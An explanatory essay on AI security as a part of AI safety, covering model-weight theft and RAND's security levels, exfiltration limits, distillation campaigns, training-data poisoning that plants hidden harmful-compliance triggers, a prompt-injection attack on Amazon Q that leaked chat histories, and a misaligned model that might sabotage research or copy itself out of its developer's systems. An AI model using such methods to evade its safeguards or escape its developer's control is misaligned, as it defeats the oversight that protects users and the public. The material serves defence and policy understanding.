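# Security as part of AI safety: protecting models, infrastructure and user trust

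## What do safety and security mean for an AI system?

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether the cause is a design flaw, an unforeseen situation, a careless user or a malicious one. AI security is the protection of those systems against people who intend to do damage or gain unauthorised access. The two fields developed largely separately, with their own research communities and funding programmes. Developers and governments now routinely pair them as "safe and secure", and OpenAI calls security essential to its mission on the page where it invites outsiders to report flaws. Whether security is part of safety depends on how the two terms are defined and on how an AI system works.

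### One chatbot, several kinds of failure

A chatbot runs on a model, which consists mostly of weights. These are learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model behaves. Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the user's text passes through successive layers of weights and comes out as a reply. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on a huge number of books, articles and web pages, then on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The developers of the most capable models keep their weights secret and let customers use the models over the internet, while others, such as DeepSeek, publish theirs. The industry calls a model an agent when it has tools that let it act, for example by reading email or booking a meeting.

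Safeguards are the measures that keep a deployed model from causing harm. Some are trained into the model's weights, such as a tendency to refuse requests for bomb recipes. Others operate outside the model, including filters that check messages, monitoring that flags suspicious use, and staff who ban accounts.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. If a mother asks how much paracetamol her child can take and the model makes up a figure that is too high, that is a safety failure, even though no attacker was involved. A competitor who coaxes the chatbot into reciting its system prompt, the standing instructions the pharmacy wrote for it, causes a security failure without harming any customer. Safety and security both fail if an intruder gets into the pharmacy's account and rewrites those instructions so that every parent gets the wrong dose. They also both fail, less obviously,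 if a thief copies a month of conversations, because a stranger then knows about customers' illnesses even though the chatbot answered every question correctly.

### What there is to protect, and where attacks fall

Security specialists aim for confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters anything without authority) and availability (the system works when people need it). *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies all three to AI. Confidentiality fails when an attacker recovers passages of the training data from a trained model, which researchers have done even with commercial chatbots. Integrity fails when someone slips corrupted examples into the training data, or when a user uses a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards forbid. Availability fails when attackers flood a service with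 dummy requests or send it "sponge examples", inputs designed to consume as much time and energy as possible.

A developer has a good deal to protect under those headings:

- the weights, because a thief can run a copy without the developer's filters or monitoring;
- the research know-how behind them, which would help a rival build an equivalent model;
- the training data and the code;
- credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that open everything else;
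- users' conversations;
- the monitoring systems, because an attacker who silences them can work unseen.

An attack on the developer's infrastructure targets the company's computers, networks, suppliers and staff accounts. It looks much like an attack on any other firm, and the defences are mostly the same. An attack on the product exploits the website, accounts or connected tools around the model, where a flaw might show one customer's conversations to another. An attack on the model's behaviour requires only text, not a break-in. The attacker may be a user who tries a jailbreak or a third party who uses prompt injection, which means planting text in material the model reads so that the model follows that text instead of the user's instructions.

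Behaviour is the hardest of these to defend. Ordinary software follows rules that programmers write, so it is largely predictable, but nobody can reliably predict how a trained model will respond to a new input. Rescorla reports that current best practice for agents is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do.

Real attacks cross these lines. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration against Amazon's business assistant, Q, in which planted text led the model to produce a web link that, when clicked, sent the user's chat history to the attacker's server. The attack exploited the model's behaviour to create the link and a product feature to extract the conversation. The attacker need not be an outsider. Rescorla counts the company that runs the model among the parties that can misbehave, since users must send it their data and trust its answers.

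### The argument for treating security as part of safety

The central argument has four steps.

1. A deployed model's safety rests on its safeguards, on tests that show how it behaves, and on people able to intervene when something goes wrong.
2. All of these run on computers and accounts. A trained refusal sits in the weights, a filter is a program on a server, a test result is a file, and switching a model off takes an account with the authority to do it.
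3. Whoever takes control of those computers and accounts can strip out the safeguards, falsify the tests and lock out the people.
4. Security is therefore necessary for safety.

Qi and colleagues similarly argue that security "can be a critical precondition for safety". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) calls it a prerequisite and gives the example of a hijacked self-driving car, where the break-in is the security failure and the crash is the safety failure.

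Step 3 uses "can be" because it concerns what an intruder could do. How much harm follows in practice depends on whether anyone wants to do it and on how much damage the model could cause without its safeguards. An unguarded film-recommendation bot is a nuisance, but an unguarded model that can help someone build a biological weapon is far more dangerous. Qi and colleagues are firmest about such cases: where failure would be catastrophic, security has to hold against the worst attack. Safeguards that a determined person can beat still have some value. Jailbreaks can get past trained refusals, for example, but those refusals reduce accidental harm among the many users who are not attacking anything. Security is therefore necessary for safety against people who are trying to defeat the safeguards, which is a narrower claim than step 4 on its own but still covers the gravest dangers.

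The argument largely does not apply to models with published weights, because anyone who downloads one can train its refusals away without breaking into anything. Rescorla concludes that society has to manage the misuse of such models where the damage occurs.

The four steps do not imply that security is enough to make an AI system safe. The pharmacy chatbot that invents a dose would be just as wrong with the best security in the industry, and Lin and colleagues mention a medical AI that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its biases. The four steps also do not justify every security measure. Qi and colleagues describe how adversarial training, which hardens a model against hostile inputs, often makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. Openness about how a model works raises a similar problem, since information that helps researchers find faults can also help attackers find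 weaknesses.

### Precedents in industry

Engineers worked on this problem long before chatbots. Functional safety is the discipline of making sure that the parts of a machine that prevent accidents, such as the valve that opens when a boiler's pressure gets too high, work when needed. Its general standard is IEC 61508, with counterparts for aircraft software (DO-178C) and road vehicles (ISO 26262). *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes the procedure. Engineers list the hazards, decide how much risk is tolerable, and add a safety function wherever the risk exceeds that limit. They then assign each function a safety integrity level, which is a target for the probability that it fails when needed. A separate family of standards, IEC 62443, covers the security of industrial control systems.

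One reason to treat safety and security separately is that an attacker can deliberately trigger failures that would otherwise be rare. Suppose that one message in a million gets the pharmacy chatbot to give a lethal answer, and that customers send a million messages a day. Chance then produces about one lethal answer a day, but someone who has found the right message can produce one every time. Qi and colleagues express this difference in machine learning terms. Safety work usually minimises the average loss over the inputs that a system is likely to receive, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(\theta, x)]$, while security work minimises the worst loss that an adversary can inflict, $\min_\theta \max_{x \in A} L(\theta, x)$. Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L$ is the loss, $D$ is the normal distribution of inputs and $A$ is the set of inputs available to an attacker.

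A safety assessment that leaves out attackers is incomplete, so engineers can combine safety and security analysis. "Security-informed safety", as Khlaaf describes it, treats a threat as another type of hazard and includes it in the same assessment as a software fault. The history of medical devices suggests that this does not happen automatically. American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make them consider cybersecurity explicitly, and Congress followed with a law in 2022. In nuclear power, safety and security stayed separate for longer. Governments negotiated over accidents and malicious acts separately, partly because a country can share its accident-prevention methods without exposing its weak points. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not suggest until 2023 that the safety and security communities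 would gain from working more closely together.

The precedent carries over to AI only in part. In March 2023, Khlaaf pointed out that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers cannot quantify its failures as they can those of a control system. Many of the methods that build confidence in ordinary software have no equivalent for models yet. AI developers can borrow the joined analysis but not the integrity levels.

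### The dispute over the two words

AI safety and security are widely agreed to be linked, but neither term has a settled definition. Cisco (2025), which sells security products, calls both terms "inconsistently defined", and its own definition of safety includes ethics, fairness and transparency. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy chatbot, in plain words, how to poison a relative, and the chatbot explains. Definitions differ on whether this is a safety failure. The working definitions in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) class it as one because they cover deliberate harms as well as accidental ones.

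| Definition | Safety concerns | Security concerns | The poison answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | Harm from AI, deliberate or accidental | Attacks on AI systems | Safety |
| Khlaaf | Harm that a system does to its surroundings | Harm that its surroundings do to a system | Safety |
| Qi and colleagues | Harm to the outside world, mostly accidental | Protecting the system from attackers | Safety; security too once the customer uses a jailbreak |
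| Lin and colleagues | Unintended harm | Intentional attack or misuse | Security |
| Rescorla | Misbehaviour on innocent input | Misbehaviour on malicious input | Security |

Lin and colleagues argue for a strict distinction between safety and security based on intent, because accidents and malice call for different tools and a team that confuses them will pick the wrong one. They use an analogy from telecommunications. Noise can garble a message, and a checksum, a short number computed from the text, will catch the error. But a forger who alters the message can recompute the checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to expose the change.

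That is a good reason to keep the distinction, but the line is hard to draw for chatbots. Rescorla notes that users often ask for forbidden things without knowing of the prohibition, and that models refuse innocent requests often enough that people learn to try again. The line is even harder to draw for agents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes in AI security the use of information-security techniques to contain potentially malicious AI agents. The adversary is then the system itself, which a definition based on outside attackers does not obviously cover.

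The choice of words has practical effects. Qi and colleagues point to a safety programme of the US National Science Foundation that explicitly excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. They also counted words in one of Meta's technical reports on its Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about AI security. Their worry is that academics will ask for "AI safety" rules with security silently included, and that officials used to separating the two will leave it out. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a standard taxonomy ninth among the most cost-effective priorities for the field, though it did not make their ten most important. They apparently regard the confusion as cheap to fix rather than grave. (Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security testing, and disclose the interest.)

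In Britain, the choice between the words "safety" and "security" became political. The government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to cover both, and the institute's early testing plans covered risks from weapons and cybercrime to biased outputs and loss of human control. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

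In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the agency's remit, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, was concerned instead that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear models for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with the AI developer Anthropic when it announced the institute's new name.

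The headline of Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, overstates the change. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the country must not ignore them. Risks from the models themselves are a core concern of AI safety, and that concern remained. The critics were right that something had changed, because bias was moved to other programmes in Kyle's department.

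The new name also gave "security" another meaning. In 2023 the government had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, but in 2025 the word referred mainly to protecting the country and its citizens from what people do with AI. Gekker and colleagues mention this national-security sense but mostly set it aside. Both names remain in official use. In May 2026 the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced a partnership between Britain's AI Security Institute and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The British institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its stated mission, to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", mentions neither safety nor security.

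## Why would the theft of a model be a safety problem?

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without most of the developer's safeguards, because those stay on the developer's servers. An intruder who wanted to disable the safeguards there would have to find them, take control of them and stay unnoticed while they were off. Weight theft is therefore the clearest case of a security failure becoming a safety failure. How bad it would be depends on what the model can do and on whether the thief could have got something similar without stealing.

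### What a thief gains

Training a leading model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), so a thousand dollars bought about 150 million words. Those prices are old, but the gap between them explains the appeal of theft. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computers and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), which it may be possible to work out from the weights.

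Suppose the stolen model knows enough biology to help someone make a pathogen. A customer who asks for that help through the developer's service faces a trained refusal, then a filter, then monitoring that may flag the account, then staff who may close it. With the stolen copy, only the trained refusal remains, and the developer never learns that anyone asked.

A stolen model's refusals are unlikely to last, because a thief can train them away just as anyone can with published weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as cheap and simple enough for small teams or even individuals to use. That description concerns people adding abilities to public models, and the report doesn't estimate the cost of removing refusals. But the technique is the same, and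 a thief who can run a frontier model probably has the computers to fine-tune it.

A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of its model. When users discover a new jailbreak, the developer can adjust its filters, retrain the model or withdraw it, but none of those fixes changes a copy on a machine it does not control. The thief can also pass the file on. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly by early 2024. RAND saw no value in guarding copies of a model that its developer has already released.

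### Who might steal weights, and how

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and listed 38 attack vectors, which are techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. A real operation would combine several. The list includes unpatched software, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, flaws in machine-learning code, bribery, extortion, eavesdropping on the signals that electronic equipment gives off, and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

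The length of the list matters because strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights if an engineer takes a bribe or a forgotten copy sits on a poorly protected server.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, defined by their people, time and money. Eight of the vectors were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals is likely to overlook them. RAND matched a security level to each class. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3.

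| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their means | Some of what it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security tests, a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or a member of staff with access | No direct reading of the weights, at most 20 people able to copy them, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
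| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Weights on physically separate machines, a hardware cap on outgoing data, about 100 security staff, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a fully isolated network or in special hardware, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

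RAND's security levels address insider threats only from SL3 up. A company at SL2 may follow all ordinary good practice and still have no serious defence against a disgruntled researcher, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for such a company. SL1 and SL2 mostly require doing familiar things thoroughly, while at SL4 the security team can veto product decisions and staff have to give up a good deal of convenience.

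These levels are informed estimates, and they are less reliable towards the top. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Estimating is difficult partly because the best attacks stay secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

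### Why a model's size helps to protect it

Unlike a password, which is only a few bytes, a frontier model is an enormous file. A defender can therefore make it harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however clever the attack.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, has a size of $S = 10^{12}$ bytes, or one terabyte. Copying it over a connection of speed $r$ takes $T = S/r$. At 10 megabytes a second that is $10^5$ seconds, or about 28 hours, so a theft that begins on Friday evening would finish before the weekend ends. At 100 kilobytes a second it is $10^7$ seconds, or about 116 days, which gives the security team months to notice. In RAND's stricter example for SL4, no more than 5 per cent of the weights' size may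 leave in a year, so the theft would take at least twenty years.

The real margin is smaller, because a thief does not need a perfect copy. RAND advises defenders to assume that a model's effective size is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory, since a model still works reasonably well at lower precision and part of it may be dangerous on its own. For the trillion-weight model, that cuts 116 days to under 12 days, and twenty years to two years. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that heavier compression could shorten a theft from months to days, though their main tests used small models.

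A low limit on outgoing data also restricts how many paying customers a developer can serve. If each user reads ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes, 100 kilobytes a second is enough for about 290,000 users, provided they spread their reading evenly over 24 hours. A service with many millions of users needs far more, and one that sends pictures needs more still. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial solution, which is to compress the replies and tighten the limit, since text compresses much better than weights do. The most capable model could also send only very short answers to a weaker one, which would write the full text outside the restricted zone.

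RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others considered them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. At least one large developer has sided with the first group, since *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as a company that uses such limits. The arithmetic also supports them, at least for models that serve few people, but it covers only theft over the network and not the physical theft of a disk.

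### Building for SL5

Some of the people who would have to meet SL5 are now trying to specify it. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project whose participants include decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders, chip suppliers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It published its first draft standard, version 0.1, in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to enable developers to reach the level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It therefore starts with buildings, chips and vetted staff, which take years to prepare.

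The design centres on a "weight enclave", a group of machines in a single building that does all the work requiring direct access to the weights. It runs only code that staff have tested and digitally signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media. A wider research network surrounds the enclave and may join several sites, but it has no connection to the outside world. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device does not expose it. Nobody may bring a phone, camera or other wireless device into the rooms or work there alone.

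A network with no outside connection cannot serve the public. The standard is mainly meant for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research, and whose most valuable model therefore works inside the company. In 2024, RAND similarly exempted models in production from full isolation and recommended a special hardware device for them. Gekker and colleagues have taken up that idea as a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant unit that would hold the weights, do all the computing internally and accept only a few simple commands. The experts they consulted ranked it eighth in importance among the field's priorities. The module is still a proposal, so models that serve the public cannot yet have the protection designed for models used inside the company.

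Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. A private company may not be able to vet its employees well enough without help from a government. No known method reliably detects malicious material that a capable adversary has planted in training data. Long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure even with the doubled encryption, in which case developers could not easily spread the training of one model over several data centres. On Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the feature that isolates a model's memory depends on the host computer's main processor, which an attacker may control, and the commercial chip designs are not intended to protect against physical attack. Chip designs take years to change, so developers who want better ones have to ask for them now. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the American think tank IFP, calls for a national effort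 to reach that level.

In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider threat, because it might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the developer's systems. Most of the barriers against spies would also contain such a model, although the draft includes no measures written specifically for that case.

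### Stealing the know-how instead

Model weights are only the finished product of AI development. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, such insights halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

An insight is harder to guard than a file. It may exist in code, in a slide deck and in a dozen people's heads at once, and an outsider may need only a short conversation to obtain it. Limits on outgoing data are useless against that. After a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, the RAND team listed 44 attack vectors. Most came from the 2024 report, but six were new:

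- former employees who take what they know to a new job;
- elicitation, or drawing information out of someone in conversation;
- surveillance from outside the building;
- surveillance from inside it;
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder;
- corrupting training data so that a model later gives insights away.

The experts worried most about people. They also judged that even amateurs could use several routes, such as misconfigured systems and former staff, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

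The report proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which supplement the security levels for model weights and correspond to the same classes of attacker. Their organising idea is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal secrecy labels and bans personal devices for AI research. At ISL4, a company restricts its researchers' foreign travel, makes them report relationships and plants false information to trace leaks. At ISL5, it forbids remote work on the protected insights, provides living quarters on site and bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

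These are heavy demands, and the safety case for them is weaker than the case for guarding weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model the same day, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. A well-equipped rival could, however, use the method in every model it builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that most insights make AI better generally, and that experts dispute whether society gains or loses when such insights spread. They take no position on which insights deserve secrecy. A method that makes weapons easier to design clearly does, but it is much less clear that public safety requires a company to control its researchers' holiday travel to protect a cheaper way to train chatbots.

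### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the technique becomes contentious when a competitor collects the answers against the owner's wishes.

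Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. By its account, they exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

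MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for about 150,000, or less than one per cent of the total. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, request data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It expressed high confidence in them, but it published a summary rather than the records, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

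In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused the same three firms, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. The published numbers do not establish that distillation is so central. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

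The defences described so far do little to block this route, because the answers are the product and the developer sends them out on purpose. If each of those 16 million answers filled a page, they would total about 48 gigabytes. One of the strictest limits RAND suggested, a cap of 5 per cent a year, would allow 50 gigabytes for the trillion-weight model, so the whole operation would have fitted under it.

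The remaining defense is to monitor customers. RAND's SL3 includes limiting how fast any one account can use the model and looking for suspicious patterns across all accounts. Attackers can evade the per-account limit by using thousands of fake accounts, so companies have to rely on detecting the patterns. Anthropic has built systems to do this, tightened identity checks on the types of account that fraudsters exploit most, and started sharing warning signs with other AI companies.

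Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem, as weight theft is, because a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a company that collects a model's answers to copy an ability has no use for refusals. But Anthropic reports no test of a distilled model to support this prediction. The copy is also normally weaker than the original, and the company that makes it can add its own safeguards. Distillation is therefore less dangerous than weight theft, but much harder to prevent.

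### Reasons to doubt the argument

The most practical reason to doubt that theft matters is that anyone may soon be able to download a comparable model. If a published model matches the stolen one within months, the thief has gained only those months. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, give this some support. They rivalled leading American models on several benchmarks, reportedly with a tenth of the computing power or less. Matching an existing model also takes less computing power over time. If the requirement halves every eight months, a newcomer two years later needs an eighth of what the pioneer used.

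This objection is right for most models, since a stolen copy of last year's chatbot endangers hardly anyone. It is weaker for the few models that could help to cause a catastrophe, because a delay of some months is then worth having if governments and companies use it to prepare. Benchmarks measure general ability, so a published model may match a secret one's average score but lack the skill that makes the secret one dangerous. A developer may also decide not to publish such a model, and RAND wanted that decision to depend on the risk. If the American agencies are right about distillation, some published models have kept up partly by copying guarded ones, and better protection would lengthen the gap. The argument that theft is a safety problem is strongest for models that companies use only internally, which may have no public counterpart and which the SL5 standard is meant for.

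Another worry is that good security could speed up an AI race between countries. A country that trusts its security can push ahead without fear of theft. A rival that can no longer steal its models has to run its own programme, and may assume the worst if it cannot see what the leader is doing. Thiergart and colleagues expect hostile states to want either to have a model that automates AI research or to keep others from having one. A state that cannot get such a model may turn to sabotage.

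Yet weak security also gives everybody a reason to hurry. A developer that expects its model to be stolen gains little by pausing for more tests, because the thief can continue from the same point without the same caution. If its lead is secure, the developer can use some of it for safety work, but security alone won't make it do so. The SL5 Task Force wants a standard that respects competitive pressure and the need to keep innovating fast, so it does not appear to be planning for a slowdown. Nobody has measured which of the two effects is larger, and the answer probably depends on who is in the lead.

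The third doubt is that "safety" may be a respectable name for protecting trade secrets. RAND acknowledged that companies always had a commercial reason to secure their models and that concern for the public came later. In its complaint about distillation, Anthropic mentions bioweapons, but it also mentions breaches of its terms of service and uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently favoured such restrictions. Fortune (2026) contrasted the accusation with what it called "industry standard practice".

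A security measure that serves a company's own interests can still protect the public, just as a bank's vault protects depositors as well as the bank. But because companies have this motive, outsiders should examine each safety claim separately and ask what the public would lose if the secret got out. The theft of weights from a model that could help start an epidemic would clearly endanger the public, while the leak of a cheaper training method might even benefit it. Anthropic's distillation case falls somewhere in between. By Anthropic's account, the three companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and working through long tasks. Those skills can be used in cyber-attacks, so the safety claim has some substance, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in protecting them because it sells them.

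## What happens if a model or its instructions are secretly altered?

Someone who secretly alters a model can do more damage than someone who steals it. A thief has to find a use for the stolen copy, and the original keeps its safeguards. An altered model already has users, who still trust it because of the developer's name and because it passed tests before the change. If an intruder rewrites a pharmacy chatbot's instructions so that it doubles every dose, parents will follow its advice as readily as they did the day before.

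Alteration is easier to undo than theft, though, because a developer can't recall stolen weights but can replace an altered model with a clean copy once it knows what happened. The harm therefore depends largely on how long the change goes unnoticed, which depends on where someone made it.

### Five places to tamper

Developers gather training data, run training code on it, store the resulting weights, add a system prompt, and then monitor the model and keep logs. An intruder or a dishonest employee could interfere at any of these steps.

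| Link in the chain | What an unauthorised change could do | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teach the model a hidden response to a chosen phrase | Staff who inspect the data, if they know what to look for |
| Training code | Add bad examples or reward wrong answers, in every model trained with that code | An engineer who reviews the code or cannot reproduce a result |
| Weights | Remove refusals or add a bias after testing | Users, if the change is crude; otherwise only someone who compares the file with the tested one |
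| System prompt | Change the answers that every user gets, at once | Users, possibly within hours if the change is crude |
| Monitoring and logs | Hide misuse, or hide one of the other alterations | Someone who tests the monitoring itself or holds a separate record |

Attackers can get in through suppliers' software at several of these points. Safety tests can miss tampering for two reasons. If someone tampers with the data or the training code, the developer tests the altered model but may never try the input that triggers the planted behaviour. If someone changes the weights or the system prompt after the tests, the results are accurate but describe a version that is no longer running.

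### How few documents it takes

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Because developers train models on public web text, anyone who can publish or edit a web page has some chance of planting a backdoor. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On that assumption, attacks get harder as models grow.

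Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest experiment of its kind at the time. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran every combination three times.

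Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the phrase and compared the perplexity of its replies, a measure of how improbable the text is. A rise of 50 was enough to indicate noticeably degraded text.

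With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the text. A larger training set therefore doesn't weaken the attack, and it gives an attacker more places to insert poisoned documents.

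Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, although Anthropic suggests that an attacker could plant the trigger on websites to make models useless whenever they read those sites. In a smaller but more worrying experiment from the same study, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights Meta has published, on harmful requests. The model refused in half of the harmful examples and complied in the other half, where a trigger followed the request. The finished model still refused almost all harmful requests that lacked the trigger and did about as well as an unpoisoned model on standard benchmarks, so testers who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service produced the same pattern.

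The study's largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and nobody knows whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for much larger models. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safeguards or corrupt code than ones that produce gibberish. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives the later training that turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant, and evidence from other studies is inconclusive. In a side experiment, the team planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have therefore not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished product.

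Anthropic also argues that defenders have some advantage because an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. The main obstacle for attackers was always getting any chosen text into a developer's dataset, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

But inspection may miss the poisoned documents. If every document in the largest training set were as long as the 250 poisoned ones, the set would contain about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have a chance of $1-(1-250/155{,}000{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 1.6 per cent, of seeing even one poisoned document. Software can scan everything and would probably notice pages of gibberish, but a poisoned document that reads like an ordinary article is much harder to find, as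 the SL5 standard acknowledges.

### The change to Grok's instructions

Altering a system prompt requires no model training and affects every user at once. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025), users noticed the same day and shared screenshots. The South African government says there is no evidence of such persecution.

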